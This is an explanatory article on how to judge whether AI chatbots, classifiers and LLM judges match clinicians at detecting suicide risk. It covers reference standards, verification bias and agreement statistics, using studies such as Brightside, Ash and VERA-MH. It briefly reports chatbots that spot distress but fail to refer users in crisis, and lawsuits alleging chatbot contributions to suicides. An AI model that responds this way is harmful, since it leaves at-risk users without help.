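# Choosing human expert baselines for judging AI risk detection

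## What it means for an AI system to match clinicians at detecting risk

Millions of people now talk to AI chatbots about their mental health, and some of them are suicidal, harming themselves, or losing touch with reality. Developers, researchers and lawmakers want software that can detect when a user is in danger. To test whether it does this well enough, researchers usually compare it with clinicians, giving the software and a group of psychiatrists, psychologists or counselors the same cases and counting how often each gets them right. The clinicians' measured performance is the clinician baseline. Clinician parity is the claim that the software does at least as well, within a stated margin.

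MedCity News (2024) reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could identify suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning suicide) "with similar accuracy to clinicians", and much faster. That description leaves out who the clinicians were, what they had to do, which cases they judged, how their answers were checked, and how much worse the model could have done and still been "similar". The clinicians were six senior psychologists and psychiatrists at Brightside Health, the telehealth company that ran the study. Without meeting the patients, they read the fifty-odd words that each one had typed on joining the service and predicted whether that patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. The predictions were checked against the patient's own answer to a questionnaire. The study gave no margin within which accuracy would count as similar.

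Despite their "similar accuracy", GPT-4 and the average clinician also made different kinds of errors. GPT-4 identified 62% of the patients who already had a plan when they joined, compared with 53% for the average clinician. But it also raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 71% of the patients who never reported suicidal thoughts, while the average clinician cleared 82%. The result is respectable but much narrower than the headline claim, because it shows only that GPT-4 was about as accurate as six senior staff at one company at guessing, from a short text, how a patient would fill in a form.

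In 2025 and 2026 the question moved from clinics to consumer products. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*, cites a RAND study in which 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and OpenAI has estimated that over a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users have died, including Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) notes that several lawsuits allege that chatbots caused or contributed to suicides. In September 2026, CBS News covered another suit over mental health harm in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

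Few cases of self-harm involving chatbots are publicly documented. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched a database of AI incidents for such cases and, after removing duplicates and composite stories, found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Most of the matching reports concerned actual physical harm or resulting lawsuits, so the count is a minimum. Even so, California has required operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods since January 2026 (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, *Beyond the Flag*, 2026).

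### Three kinds of detector

"The system" in a parity claim can be any of three pieces of software, the first of which is the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to respond with supportive language and point to a crisis line when a user wants to hurt themselves. Anthropic rewards its chatbot Claude for appropriate answers during training and gives it written guidance before each conversation. Such a chatbot raises no separate flag, so an evaluator has to infer from the reply whether it detected risk. A chatbot that detected the risk but answered badly can look like one that missed it.

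A separate classifier can also monitor the conversation as it happens. Anthropic runs a small model on Claude.ai that scans active conversations, and a banner with links to human support appears when the model detects possible suicidal ideation. Anthropic also built it to flag fictional scenarios centered on suicide, so a clinician judging only whether the user is at risk would consider some of its correct flags false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a longer process that a flag can start. Automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small team of trained people reviews the situation, and if they share the concern, a person the user chose in advance gets a message. Anyone comparing this process with clinicians has to decide whether "the system" includes only the software or also the reviewers.

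The remaining kind is a language model that reads finished conversations, often called a judge. In VERA-MH, an open-source safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, a language model plays a user, the chatbot under test answers, and a judge scores the transcript. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians score the same 90 conversations as the judge and found that the judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another. This result shows parity in scoring a chatbot's conduct, and is not evidence that a chatbot spots suicidal users as well as a clinician does.

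Developers combine the three, which makes the resulting figures hard to interpret. Slingshot, the company behind the mental health chatbot Ash, studied 20,000 real conversations. Insel reports that a judge flagged 800 of them as high risk, and that the live classifier had already caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found 80 to be high risk. Ash had still given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of those 80. Insel gives the result as 3 misses in 800, or 0.38%.

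That figure describes the whole product. The classifier alone missed 80 conversations, roughly 15% of the 536 that count as high risk if all 456 of its flags were right. The denominator of 800 is also generous, because it includes 264 conversations that the clinicians reviewed and did not find to be high risk. The figures also leave out any cases that the judge overlooked among the other 19,200 conversations, which is why Insel calls the figures a lower bound.

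### Four tasks and one message

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "I've been putting my tablets aside. Everyone would cope better without me, but I'd never do it before my sister's wedding in June." The chatbot replies that it is sorry the user feels low and suggests an early night. Whether it detected the risk depends on what "detecting risk" means, and people use the term for at least four different tasks.

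If the task is to notice ideation that a person has expressed, the text alone is enough to show that the right answer is yes, although the reader has to infer it because the user never writes the word "suicide". Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, list the feeling of being a burden among the implicit signals that are harder to detect than a plain statement. The newest claim that AI matches clinicians is about this task. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, with or without ideation, at various depths in therapy and synthetic transcripts and asked 49 models and 8 clinicians for a yes or no. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that were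 right and runs from 0 to 1. The clinicians averaged 0.86 whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns of conversation. The models got worse as the conversation lengthened, but at 200 turns eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians.

Grading severity means judging how serious a risk is, as well as whether it is present. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels: Indicator (suicide comes up, with no sign of personal risk), Ideation (hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan), Behavior (active thoughts with signs such as access to means) and Attempt (a past or imminent attempt). The message about the tablets fits Behavior. According to them, a clinician would respond to it by evaluating the person promptly and helping to put the means out of reach, but would respond to an Ideation message such as "I wish I wasn't here" with safety planning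 and a scheduled follow-up.

Software can separate lower from higher risk well and still be poor at assigning the exact level. On 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, OpenAI's moderation tool scored an F1 of 0.860 at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones. Its average across all four levels was 0.395, because it put too many posts in the most severe category. Language models averaged 0.562 when their instructions spelled out the clinical criteria. These scores measure agreement with a single psychiatrist, who labeled every post and wrote those instructions. OpenAI also built its tool to flag content that breaks a platform's rules, not to identify authors at risk. An author can be at risk even when the post would harm hardly anyone who read it, as with the message about the tablets.

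A prediction of later self-harm can only be checked by finding out what happens to the user after the message. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. On those odds, "no" is the best prediction of whether a given high-risk user will die, even though the severity grade calls for prompt evaluation. If the user is alive two years later, a clinician who acted on the grade made no mistake and may have helped prevent a death.

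Studies of prediction therefore use later records. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* describes one that used emergency department visits to follow up clinicians' assessments of 89,957 patients in 12 hospitals. The Brightside study shows that the task affects performance even when the readers and the kind of text stay the same. For patients who reported a plan only later in treatment, the share identified fell from 62% to 46% for GPT-4 and from 53% to 40% for the average clinician.

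Judging whether the chatbot's reply was safe means assessing the software rather than the user. The reply suggesting an early night fails because the VERA-MH rubric rates a chatbot "High Potential for Harm" if it neither asks about suicidal thoughts nor offers crisis resources when the situation calls for them. If the chatbot had responded to the same message by asking directly about suicidal thoughts and pointing to a crisis line, its rating would have been different.

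Models have matched professionals at judging replies to suicidal ideation since 2024. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain (2025) had three models rate replies to 24 hypothetical patients and measured how far their ratings were from those of expert suicidologists, so a lower score is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7. In an earlier study, master's-level counselors who had just taken a training course scored 41.0. McBain cautions that "serving as referee is not the same as active engagement."

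A chatbot can detect risk well and still respond to it poorly. In early runs of VERA-MH, reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), the judge rated 85.7% of Claude Opus's conversations as best practice at detecting risk, but 34.3% as neutral or a missed opportunity at asking about it. The judge tended to be more lenient than clinicians. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports the same gap in newer research, which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate outcomes for recognizing risk, asking about safety, the urgency of the response and timely real-world intervention.

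### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Scoring for any task starts from a table like this one, which uses invented numbers. A detector reads 1,000 conversations, and in 100 of them the user is truly at risk.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Consider a detector that screens 1,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a person at risk. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk cases that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases not at risk that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half the alarms are false even though sensitivity and specificity both look good. Accuracy, the share of all conversations that the detector classifies correctly, is 89%.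 A detector that never flagged anyone would score 90%, so accuracy alone is not good evidence that a detector matches clinicians.

Most classifiers give each conversation a score and flag those that score at or above the alarm threshold. If the developer raises the threshold, the detector might flag 60 of the 100 at-risk users and only 18 of the other 900. Positive predictive value rises to 77%, but the detector misses 40 people in danger. With a low threshold, it might flag 95 of the 100 and 360 of the 900, so only about one flag in five is correct. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called an operating point.

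The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve joins these points. Its horizontal axis shows the false alarm rate, which is 100% minus specificity, and its vertical axis shows sensitivity. The invented detector's curve passes through a 2% false alarm rate with 60% sensitivity, then 10% with 80%, and then 40% with 95%. Random guessing would produce a diagonal line from the bottom left to the top right, and a better detector's curve bows further toward the top left. The area under the curve summarizes performance as the chance that a randomly chosen at-risk conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

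Clinicians who answer yes or no produce a single point rather than a curve. Suppose the clinicians in this example flag 70 of the 100 at-risk users and 45 of the other 900, a false alarm rate of 5%. Their point falls on or very near the detector's curve, so the two are about equally good at telling risk from safety. But at its middle setting, the detector catches ten more at-risk users and raises twice as many false alarms, so reporting only one of these differences would make it look better or worse than the clinicians.

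Something like this may have happened at Brightside, where GPT-4 had higher sensitivity and the clinicians had higher specificity. When GPT-4 was also told whether the patient had ever attempted suicide, its sensitivity rose to 84% and its specificity fell to 51%. The clinicians also varied. Working from the typed text alone, one caught 32% of the patients with a plan and cleared 95% of the others, while another caught 66% and cleared 69%. Averaging the six clinicians' results hides the fact that they were using different thresholds.

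### Alarm threshold and parity margin

The alarm threshold and the parity margin are easy to confuse because both are cut-offs that somebody has to choose. The alarm threshold is a setting of the detector. OpenAI meant alarm thresholds when it wrote in 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content and that it was "tuning those thresholds". Changing them alters which conversations trigger a safeguard. A chatbot that detects risk only through its replies has no such setting, so its developer has to change its training or instructions to make it more or less likely to raise the subject of risk.

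The parity margin is the largest shortfall against clinicians that still counts as parity. Researchers set it before the test, as part of the study design. If clinicians catch 70% of at-risk users and the margin is five percentage points, a detector whose true sensitivity is 66% passes and one at 60% fails. With a ten-point margin, both would pass, even though they flag the same users as before. Specificity needs its own margin, because otherwise a detector that flagged every conversation would pass with a sensitivity of 100%.

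The team also has to set the alarm threshold before the comparison begins. The hypothetical detector fails on sensitivity at its strictest threshold and passes at the middle one, so a team that chooses the threshold after seeing the clinicians' results has a good chance of finding one that passes.

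## Deciding which cases were truly high risk

Every figure in the invented table depended on knowing which 100 of the 1,000 users were truly at risk. In a real test, somebody has to decide that for each user, and the basis for the decision is called the reference standard. No blood test or biopsy exists for suicide risk, so researchers rely on one of four substitutes: the consensus of experts, a structured interview, the person's own report, or what the person later does. The same user can count as high risk under one standard and not under another, so a system that matches clinicians under one may do worse or better than them under another.

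### Four substitutes for the truth

In expert consensus, two or more clinicians read the case and agree on a label. It suits chatbot conversations because nobody has to contact the user. Szoke used it in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* to test ASTRA, software that reads whole therapy conversations. Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations, and human coders agreed on which of eight risky behaviors each one contained. The software's sensitivity against those labels ranged from 55% to 100%, depending on the behavior. Consensus captures only what a trained reader can find in the text, so it misses whatever the user left out. It also takes clinicians' time. Bentley and colleagues capped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the rating work even.

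An expert panel can be a weak standard for deciding which cases were truly high risk. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that treated a panel's diagnosis as the truth, 30 of them on psychiatric disorders. Of the studies that reported panel size, 46% used two members and 29% used three. Only 36% described how the panel handled disagreements, and 83% left out some key part of the method. A two-person panel's "consensus" may be just the more senior member's opinion, and readers can't tell if the study doesn't report how disagreements were settled.

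A structured interview puts the same questions to everyone. In the widely used Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, the interviewer asks about a wish to be dead, then about active thoughts of suicide, a method, an intention to act and a specific plan, and separately about past attempts and preparations. An interview can reveal a plan that the person never typed, so it can identify a case that every reader of the transcript missed. But someone has to reach the user before their state changes and be ready to act if the answers indicate danger. Researchers often cannot reach the anonymous users of a consumer chatbot, and the users who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse.

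Self-report by questionnaire, which the Brightside study used, costs far less. People know things about themselves that no reader can know, but they can also withhold them. Interviews have the same weakness, since Insel writes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she hid from her therapist. If she had hidden it on a questionnaire as well, a study that treated her answers as the truth would have counted a correct flag on her chats as a false alarm.

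Later behavior, taken from records of attempts, hospital visits and deaths, is the measure closest to what everyone is trying to prevent. It does not depend on anyone's reading of a text or on what the person chose to admit. But the records omit people who were in real danger and never acted, and attempts that never reached a hospital. A correct flag that leads to help and averts an attempt also looks like a false alarm. And deaths are so rare that, by Litman's estimate, researchers would have to follow roughly 3,000 high-risk people for a couple of years to observe 100 deaths.

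Studies with simulated users can avoid the problem by assigning each user's risk level in advance. Bentley and colleagues gave each of their ten user profiles a suicide risk level (None, Low, High or Immediate) and a style of disclosure. The label is then certain, but a simulated user told to disclose little could finish the conversation without writing anything that would let a clinician or a chatbot detect the risk.

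The right way to decide which cases were high risk depends on what the developer claims. If it claims that its system notices ideation that people have expressed, a panel that reads the same text is a reasonable judge, and what the user later tells an interviewer hardly matters. If it claims that the system can tell who is in danger, adding more readers of the same text cannot show whether that claim is true.

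### When clinicians grade clinicians

Suppose that three clinicians read the message about the tablets from the previous section. Two see low mood and one sees a person gathering the means to die, so the majority label is "not at risk". If a system flags the message, the test counts this as a false alarm, even though the system noticed a risk that two of the clinicians missed. When clinician consensus is treated as the truth, a system can score no higher than perfect agreement with it. The test can therefore show how well a system imitates clinicians, but not whether it detects more than they do.

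The reverse problem arises when the clinicians who supply the baseline also sit on the panel that labels the cases, because each clinician's vote helps decide the correct label. Suppose three clinicians label every case by tossing a coin, and the majority label is taken as the truth. A clinician disagrees with the majority only when both of the others choose the opposite label, which happens a quarter of the time, so each clinician scores 75% on average. A system that also tosses a coin but has no vote scores 50% on average, so the clinicians appear more accurate even though neither they nor the system has any skill.

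*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the correct labels are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. On such cases, a clinician's score can depend more on having a vote on the panel than on skill.

Scoring each clinician against only the others fixes this. *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging* did so with five experts who had all scored the same nights of sleep. The researchers compared each expert with the consensus of the other four and, when those four tied, used the score from the one who usually agreed best with the rest. In the coin example, this method lowers every clinician's score to 50%, the same as the system's.

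The system should be scored against the same reduced panels as the humans, or the two will have different answer keys. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a test on this principle. They set one person aside and, for each case, work out what share of the remaining people chose that person's label and what share chose the model's. They count how often the model does at least as well as the person and how often the person does at least as well as the model, then repeat this for everyone on the panel. The model passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of the people. That allowance works much like a parity margin, but saving clinicians' time is a weak reason to accept more missed suicidal users.

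The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 cases. It was designed for panels where everyone rates every case, which clinicians seldom have time to do. Bentley and colleagues, for example, rotated their six raters and gave each one 10 to 20 conversations at a time. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles panels where each person rates only some of the cases. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each case, replaces one with the model's rating, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 cases are often enough for this method.

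Leave-one-out scoring removes the clinicians' unearned advantage, but it doesn't help the system that noticed the tablets. If all the clinicians miss the same warning signs, each will still score well against the others. To show that a system detects risk that clinicians miss, researchers need information that neither had during the test, such as an interview or later records.

A panel's labels can also be biased in the system's favor. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes incorporation bias, which arises when the result under test helps to form the reference diagnosis. Clinicians who can see that the software has flagged a conversation before they label it may be more likely to agree with the flag, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

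### How errors in the reference change the score

Suppose that the reference standard makes mistakes and that these have nothing to do with the system's own mistakes. Let p be the prevalence, a and b the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and s and c those of the system. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for the sensitivity that the system will appear to have:

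apparent sensitivity = [p·a·s + (1 − p)(1 − b)(1 − c)] ÷ [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The denominator is the share of all cases that the reference labels as at risk, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share of all cases that both the reference and the system flag.

In a set of 4,000 conversations with a prevalence of 10%, 400 users are truly at risk. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the reference has a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity. The reference correctly labels 320 of the 400 as at risk and wrongly labels 180 of the other 3,600 as at risk, for a total of 500. The system flags 288 of the 320 and, by coincidence, 9 of the 180. It therefore appears to catch 297 of 500, or 59%, when it really catches 90% of the users at risk. Most of its apparent misses are people who were never at risk. Its apparent specificity falls only from 95% to 93%.

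The distortion from an imperfect reference depends on prevalence. If half the users were at risk, the same system and reference would give an apparent sensitivity of 85%. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that people often recommend sensitivity and specificity because they do not depend on prevalence, but that this independence holds only when the reference is perfect.

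A comparison with clinicians can still produce the right ranking despite this kind of error. A clinician with a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, whose mistakes, like the system's, are independent of the reference's, would appear to catch 53% of high-risk cases, compared with 59% for the system. Both figures are far too low, but the system still correctly ranks higher. However, a clinician with the same training and habits as those behind the reference might make nearly all the same mistakes. If the mistakes were identical, the clinician would appear to catch 100% and the better system still only 59%, reversing the ranking.

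Shared errors can inflate a system's score in the same way. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the best and worst scores a system could get when researchers treat a language model's labels as the truth, depending on how much the system's errors overlap with those in the labels. The same calculation for the 4,000 conversations gives an apparent sensitivity anywhere from 56% to 100%. The accuracy of the system and of the reference stays the same throughout that range, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

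Even a moderate correlation between a test's errors and those of the reference can make the test look more accurate than it is. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that catches 80% of cases appears to catch 96% when the correlation is 0.4. According to Foody, a classifier usually looks worse than it is when its errors are independent of the reference's, but looks better when the errors are strongly correlated.

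Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume independence when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. A language model and a panel of clinicians who read the same transcript do not obviously meet that condition. Neither can see a plan that the user concealed, and both may take the same dark joke literally. A system could therefore look better than it is when checked against a transcript panel, and it could look worse when checked against interviews.

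Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that a result weakened when they changed the reference labels. They had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an AI model trained on a public repository's labels. Scored against the repository's labels, the help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of three radiology doctors graded the same images and called 23 of them indeterminate. Scored against the panel's labels for the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain small enough to be chance. The first gain may have been larger because the model had learned the repository's mistakes, so students who followed it into an error were marked correct. But the panel members often disagreed, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel's labels are closer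 to the truth.

In principle, researchers can calculate a test's true sensitivity and specificity from the apparent figures if they know how accurate the reference is. In Sherwin's example, a test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's true figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference's figures are 75% and 90% instead, the test's true figures are 85% and 100%. The correction is accurate only if the reference's figures are, and for a panel of clinicians judging suicide risk, those figures would have to come from some better standard. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* offers another method for tests in which both the result and the reference depend on expert readings. It uses a measure of how consistently the experts interpret the same material.

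### The unread conversations in the Ash study

In large studies of real conversations, clinicians cannot read every case, so most are never labelled as high risk or not. Clinicians usually read the ones that software has flagged. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the resulting distortion verification bias. If researchers check only the positive results, they find the false alarms but not the misses, so sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low.

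*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), Slingshot's study of Ash, sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. The judge evaluated each conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged but the live classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it at least once. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December a conversation needed at least three flags.

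Insel's counts match those in the paper. But Insel calls the 80 conversations the classifier missed "high risk", whereas the psychologists confirmed only that these contained suicidal or self-injury content. The three in which the user got no crisis resources all concerned self-injury rather than suicide.

A later version of the paper defines the failure rate as a share of the conversations that clinicians confirmed as high risk, rather than of the 800 that the judge flagged. Three failures among 80 confirmed conversations is a rate of 3.75%, about ten times the published 0.38%.

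No clinician read the 456 conversations that the classifier caught. The standard of truth for those was agreement between two pieces of software, while people reviewed the other 344. Radiologists call this use of two standards differential verification. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of a clot during follow-up.

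The other gap is the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. Some of its likely omissions are predictable from its written instructions, which treat an explicit promise not to act as strong protection. Under those instructions, the judge should usually not flag a user who makes such a promise while engaging with therapy and seeking help, even if the user has passive thoughts of death. A psychologist looking for any suicidal ideation would want to include many of those users.

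Stamatis and colleagues later partly filled both gaps. They drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and had clinicians read them without knowing what the software had flagged. The clinicians found 6 with suicidal or self-injury content, and the judge had flagged all 6. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

The random sample also casts doubt on the classifier's apparent performance. The previous section's estimate that it missed roughly 15% of cases assumed that all 456 of its flags were right. If they were, the 20,000 conversations would contain at least 536 cases, and a random sample of 600 should include about 16. The clinicians found 6, which implies about 200 cases in total. Since the classifier missed at least 80, its sensitivity would then be no more than about 60%. This estimate is also loose, because the sample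 is compatible with anything from about 75 to 430 cases, and so with any sensitivity up to roughly 80%. But even the top of that range is below 536, so the sample fits poorly with the assumption that all 456 flags were right.

None of the 600 conversations contained a failure, meaning a case in which the user got no crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues conclude from this that failures affect fewer than 0.5% of conversations. They use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n after zero events in n cases. That limit applies to all conversations, most of which involve no risk. Half a percent of 20,000 is 100 conversations, or half of the estimated 200 cases. The study found only three failures, and the true number may well be close to that, but the random sample alone cannot rule out a much higher number.

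Statistical corrections for verification bias only work if at least some of the unflagged cases were checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that the standard corrections become unreliable when those checks find few missed cases, as happens with a good detector and a rare condition.

Reading only the flagged conversations shows what share of the flags are right. It can also support a comparison with clinicians, provided that the system and the clinicians screen the same conversations and somebody checks every flag from either side against an independent standard. If the system's flags include 90 confirmed cases and the clinicians' flags include 75, the system is 1.2 times as sensitive as the clinicians, because the unknown total number of cases is the same for both and cancels out. To learn whether the system caught 90 cases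 out of 100 or out of 300, someone has to read a large enough random sample of the unflagged conversations.

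## How far clinicians agree with one another

If two clinicians read the same 200 conversations and give different answers on 50 of them, one clinician is wrong on each of those 50, and no system can agree with both. Disagreement among clinicians therefore limits how far researchers can trust expert labels and how high any system can score against them. Agreement shows only that clinicians apply a standard consistently, because they can all miss the same warning signs.

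### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer, here 150 of 200, or 75%. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often the clinicians flag users. If each flags 100 of the 200 users, two people flagging at random at that rate would both flag about 50 and both clear about 50, so they would agree on about 100 cases, far fewer than the clinicians' 150. If each flags only 30, random flagging would produce agreement on about 149 cases, nearly all of them users whom neither flagged. The clinicians would then have agreed on only one more case than expected by chance. They would both have flagged just 5 users, and each would have flagged 25 whom the other cleared.

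Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most by which it could:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' flagging rates plus the product of their clearing rates. If the raters agree on 75% of users and each flags half, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If they agree just as often but each flags 15%, chance agreement is 0.745 and kappa is (0.75 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.02. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it.

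Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from everyone's pooled ratings would differ. For the clinicians who each flag 15%, alpha is also about 0.02. Alpha is useful because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) explains, it works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings, and can count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. That suits clinical panels, where few people have time to rate every case.

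Researchers often describe agreement scores using Landis and Koch's labels, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

### The dispute over kappa when risk is rare

Cohen's kappa depends on how many users are at risk, as well as on the clinicians' skill. Two clinicians might each catch 80% of at-risk users and clear 95% of the others, with independent mistakes. If half the users are at risk, the clinicians agree on 79% of cases and kappa is 0.58. If 2% are at risk, they agree on 90% of cases, but kappa falls to 0.18. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call this the paradox of Cohen's kappa and argue for an alternative, Gwet's AC1.

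AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers and an average flagging rate of p, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as flags become rarer, while kappa's estimate grows. Another alternative, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa), always sets chance agreement at 50%.

The choice of agreement statistic can change a study's conclusion. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of raters' diagnoses of personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial", although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale does not apply to AC1. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of risk assessment in Dutch secure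 youth care, used Gwet's coefficient on the grounds that kappa and alpha tend to underestimate agreement on rare outcomes such as suicide.

The next table shows all of these measures for the 200 conversations. Positive agreement is the share of flags from either clinician that the other also raised. The last column shows what the measures would be if the clinicians flagged 15% of users at random.

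| | Each flags half | Each flags 15% | Each flags 15% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| AC1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Positive agreement | 75% | 17% | 15% |

People who haven't read the conversations get an AC1 score of 0.66, and would get 0.90 if they flagged 5% at random. Menzner and Leidner point out that both AC1 and PABAK can be positive when raters answer independently of one another, as long as one answer is much more common. This is a serious drawback in a test of risk detection, because a high score may show only that both raters seldom flag anyone.

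Kappa also has defenders. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very difficult to achieve in any very homogeneous population. On this view, a low kappa for a rare risk is accurate. In the example with 2% prevalence, when one clinician flags a user, the other has only a 23% chance of flagging them too, which matters to a company that plans to act on a single clinician's flag.

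*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and concluded that kappa estimates agreement poorly. But its benchmark was Holley and Guilford's G, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which does not adjust for how often each rater flags a case. Coefficients that behave like G were therefore bound to do well.

A low kappa for rare risk is therefore informative, but kappas from samples with very different prevalence are not comparable. The same two clinicians could have a kappa of 0.58 on a balanced test set and 0.18 on ordinary chatbot traffic. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it. For suicide risk, studies should also report positive agreement, because the flags matter most.

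### The VERA-MH validation

In the validation of Spring Health's VERA-MH test, Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations, 30 with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated them. Two were psychologists and four were counselors or family therapists. One psychologist and two of the other four rated each conversation on five questions: whether the chatbot detected potential risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation, and kept to the limits of an AI. For each question, they chose "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". This gave 450 items with three ratings each.

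All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 items, split two to one on 113, and gave three different ratings on one. The paper states that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, but this is the share of items that were not unanimous. Of the 1,350 pairs of ratings on the same item, 229 (17%) disagreed. If the same ratings were shuffled at random across items, about 975 pairs would disagree, so alpha is 1 − 229/975, or 0.77. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.82, above the team's preset minimum of 0.70.

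The most common disagreement was also the most extreme, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm" in 63 of the 229 pairs. The scoring rules help explain this, because the worst thing a rater finds decides the rating. On confirming risk, a chatbot that asks one clear question about suicide can earn "best practice", while one that doesn't gets "high potential for harm". Two clinicians who disagree about whether a vague question counts can therefore give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

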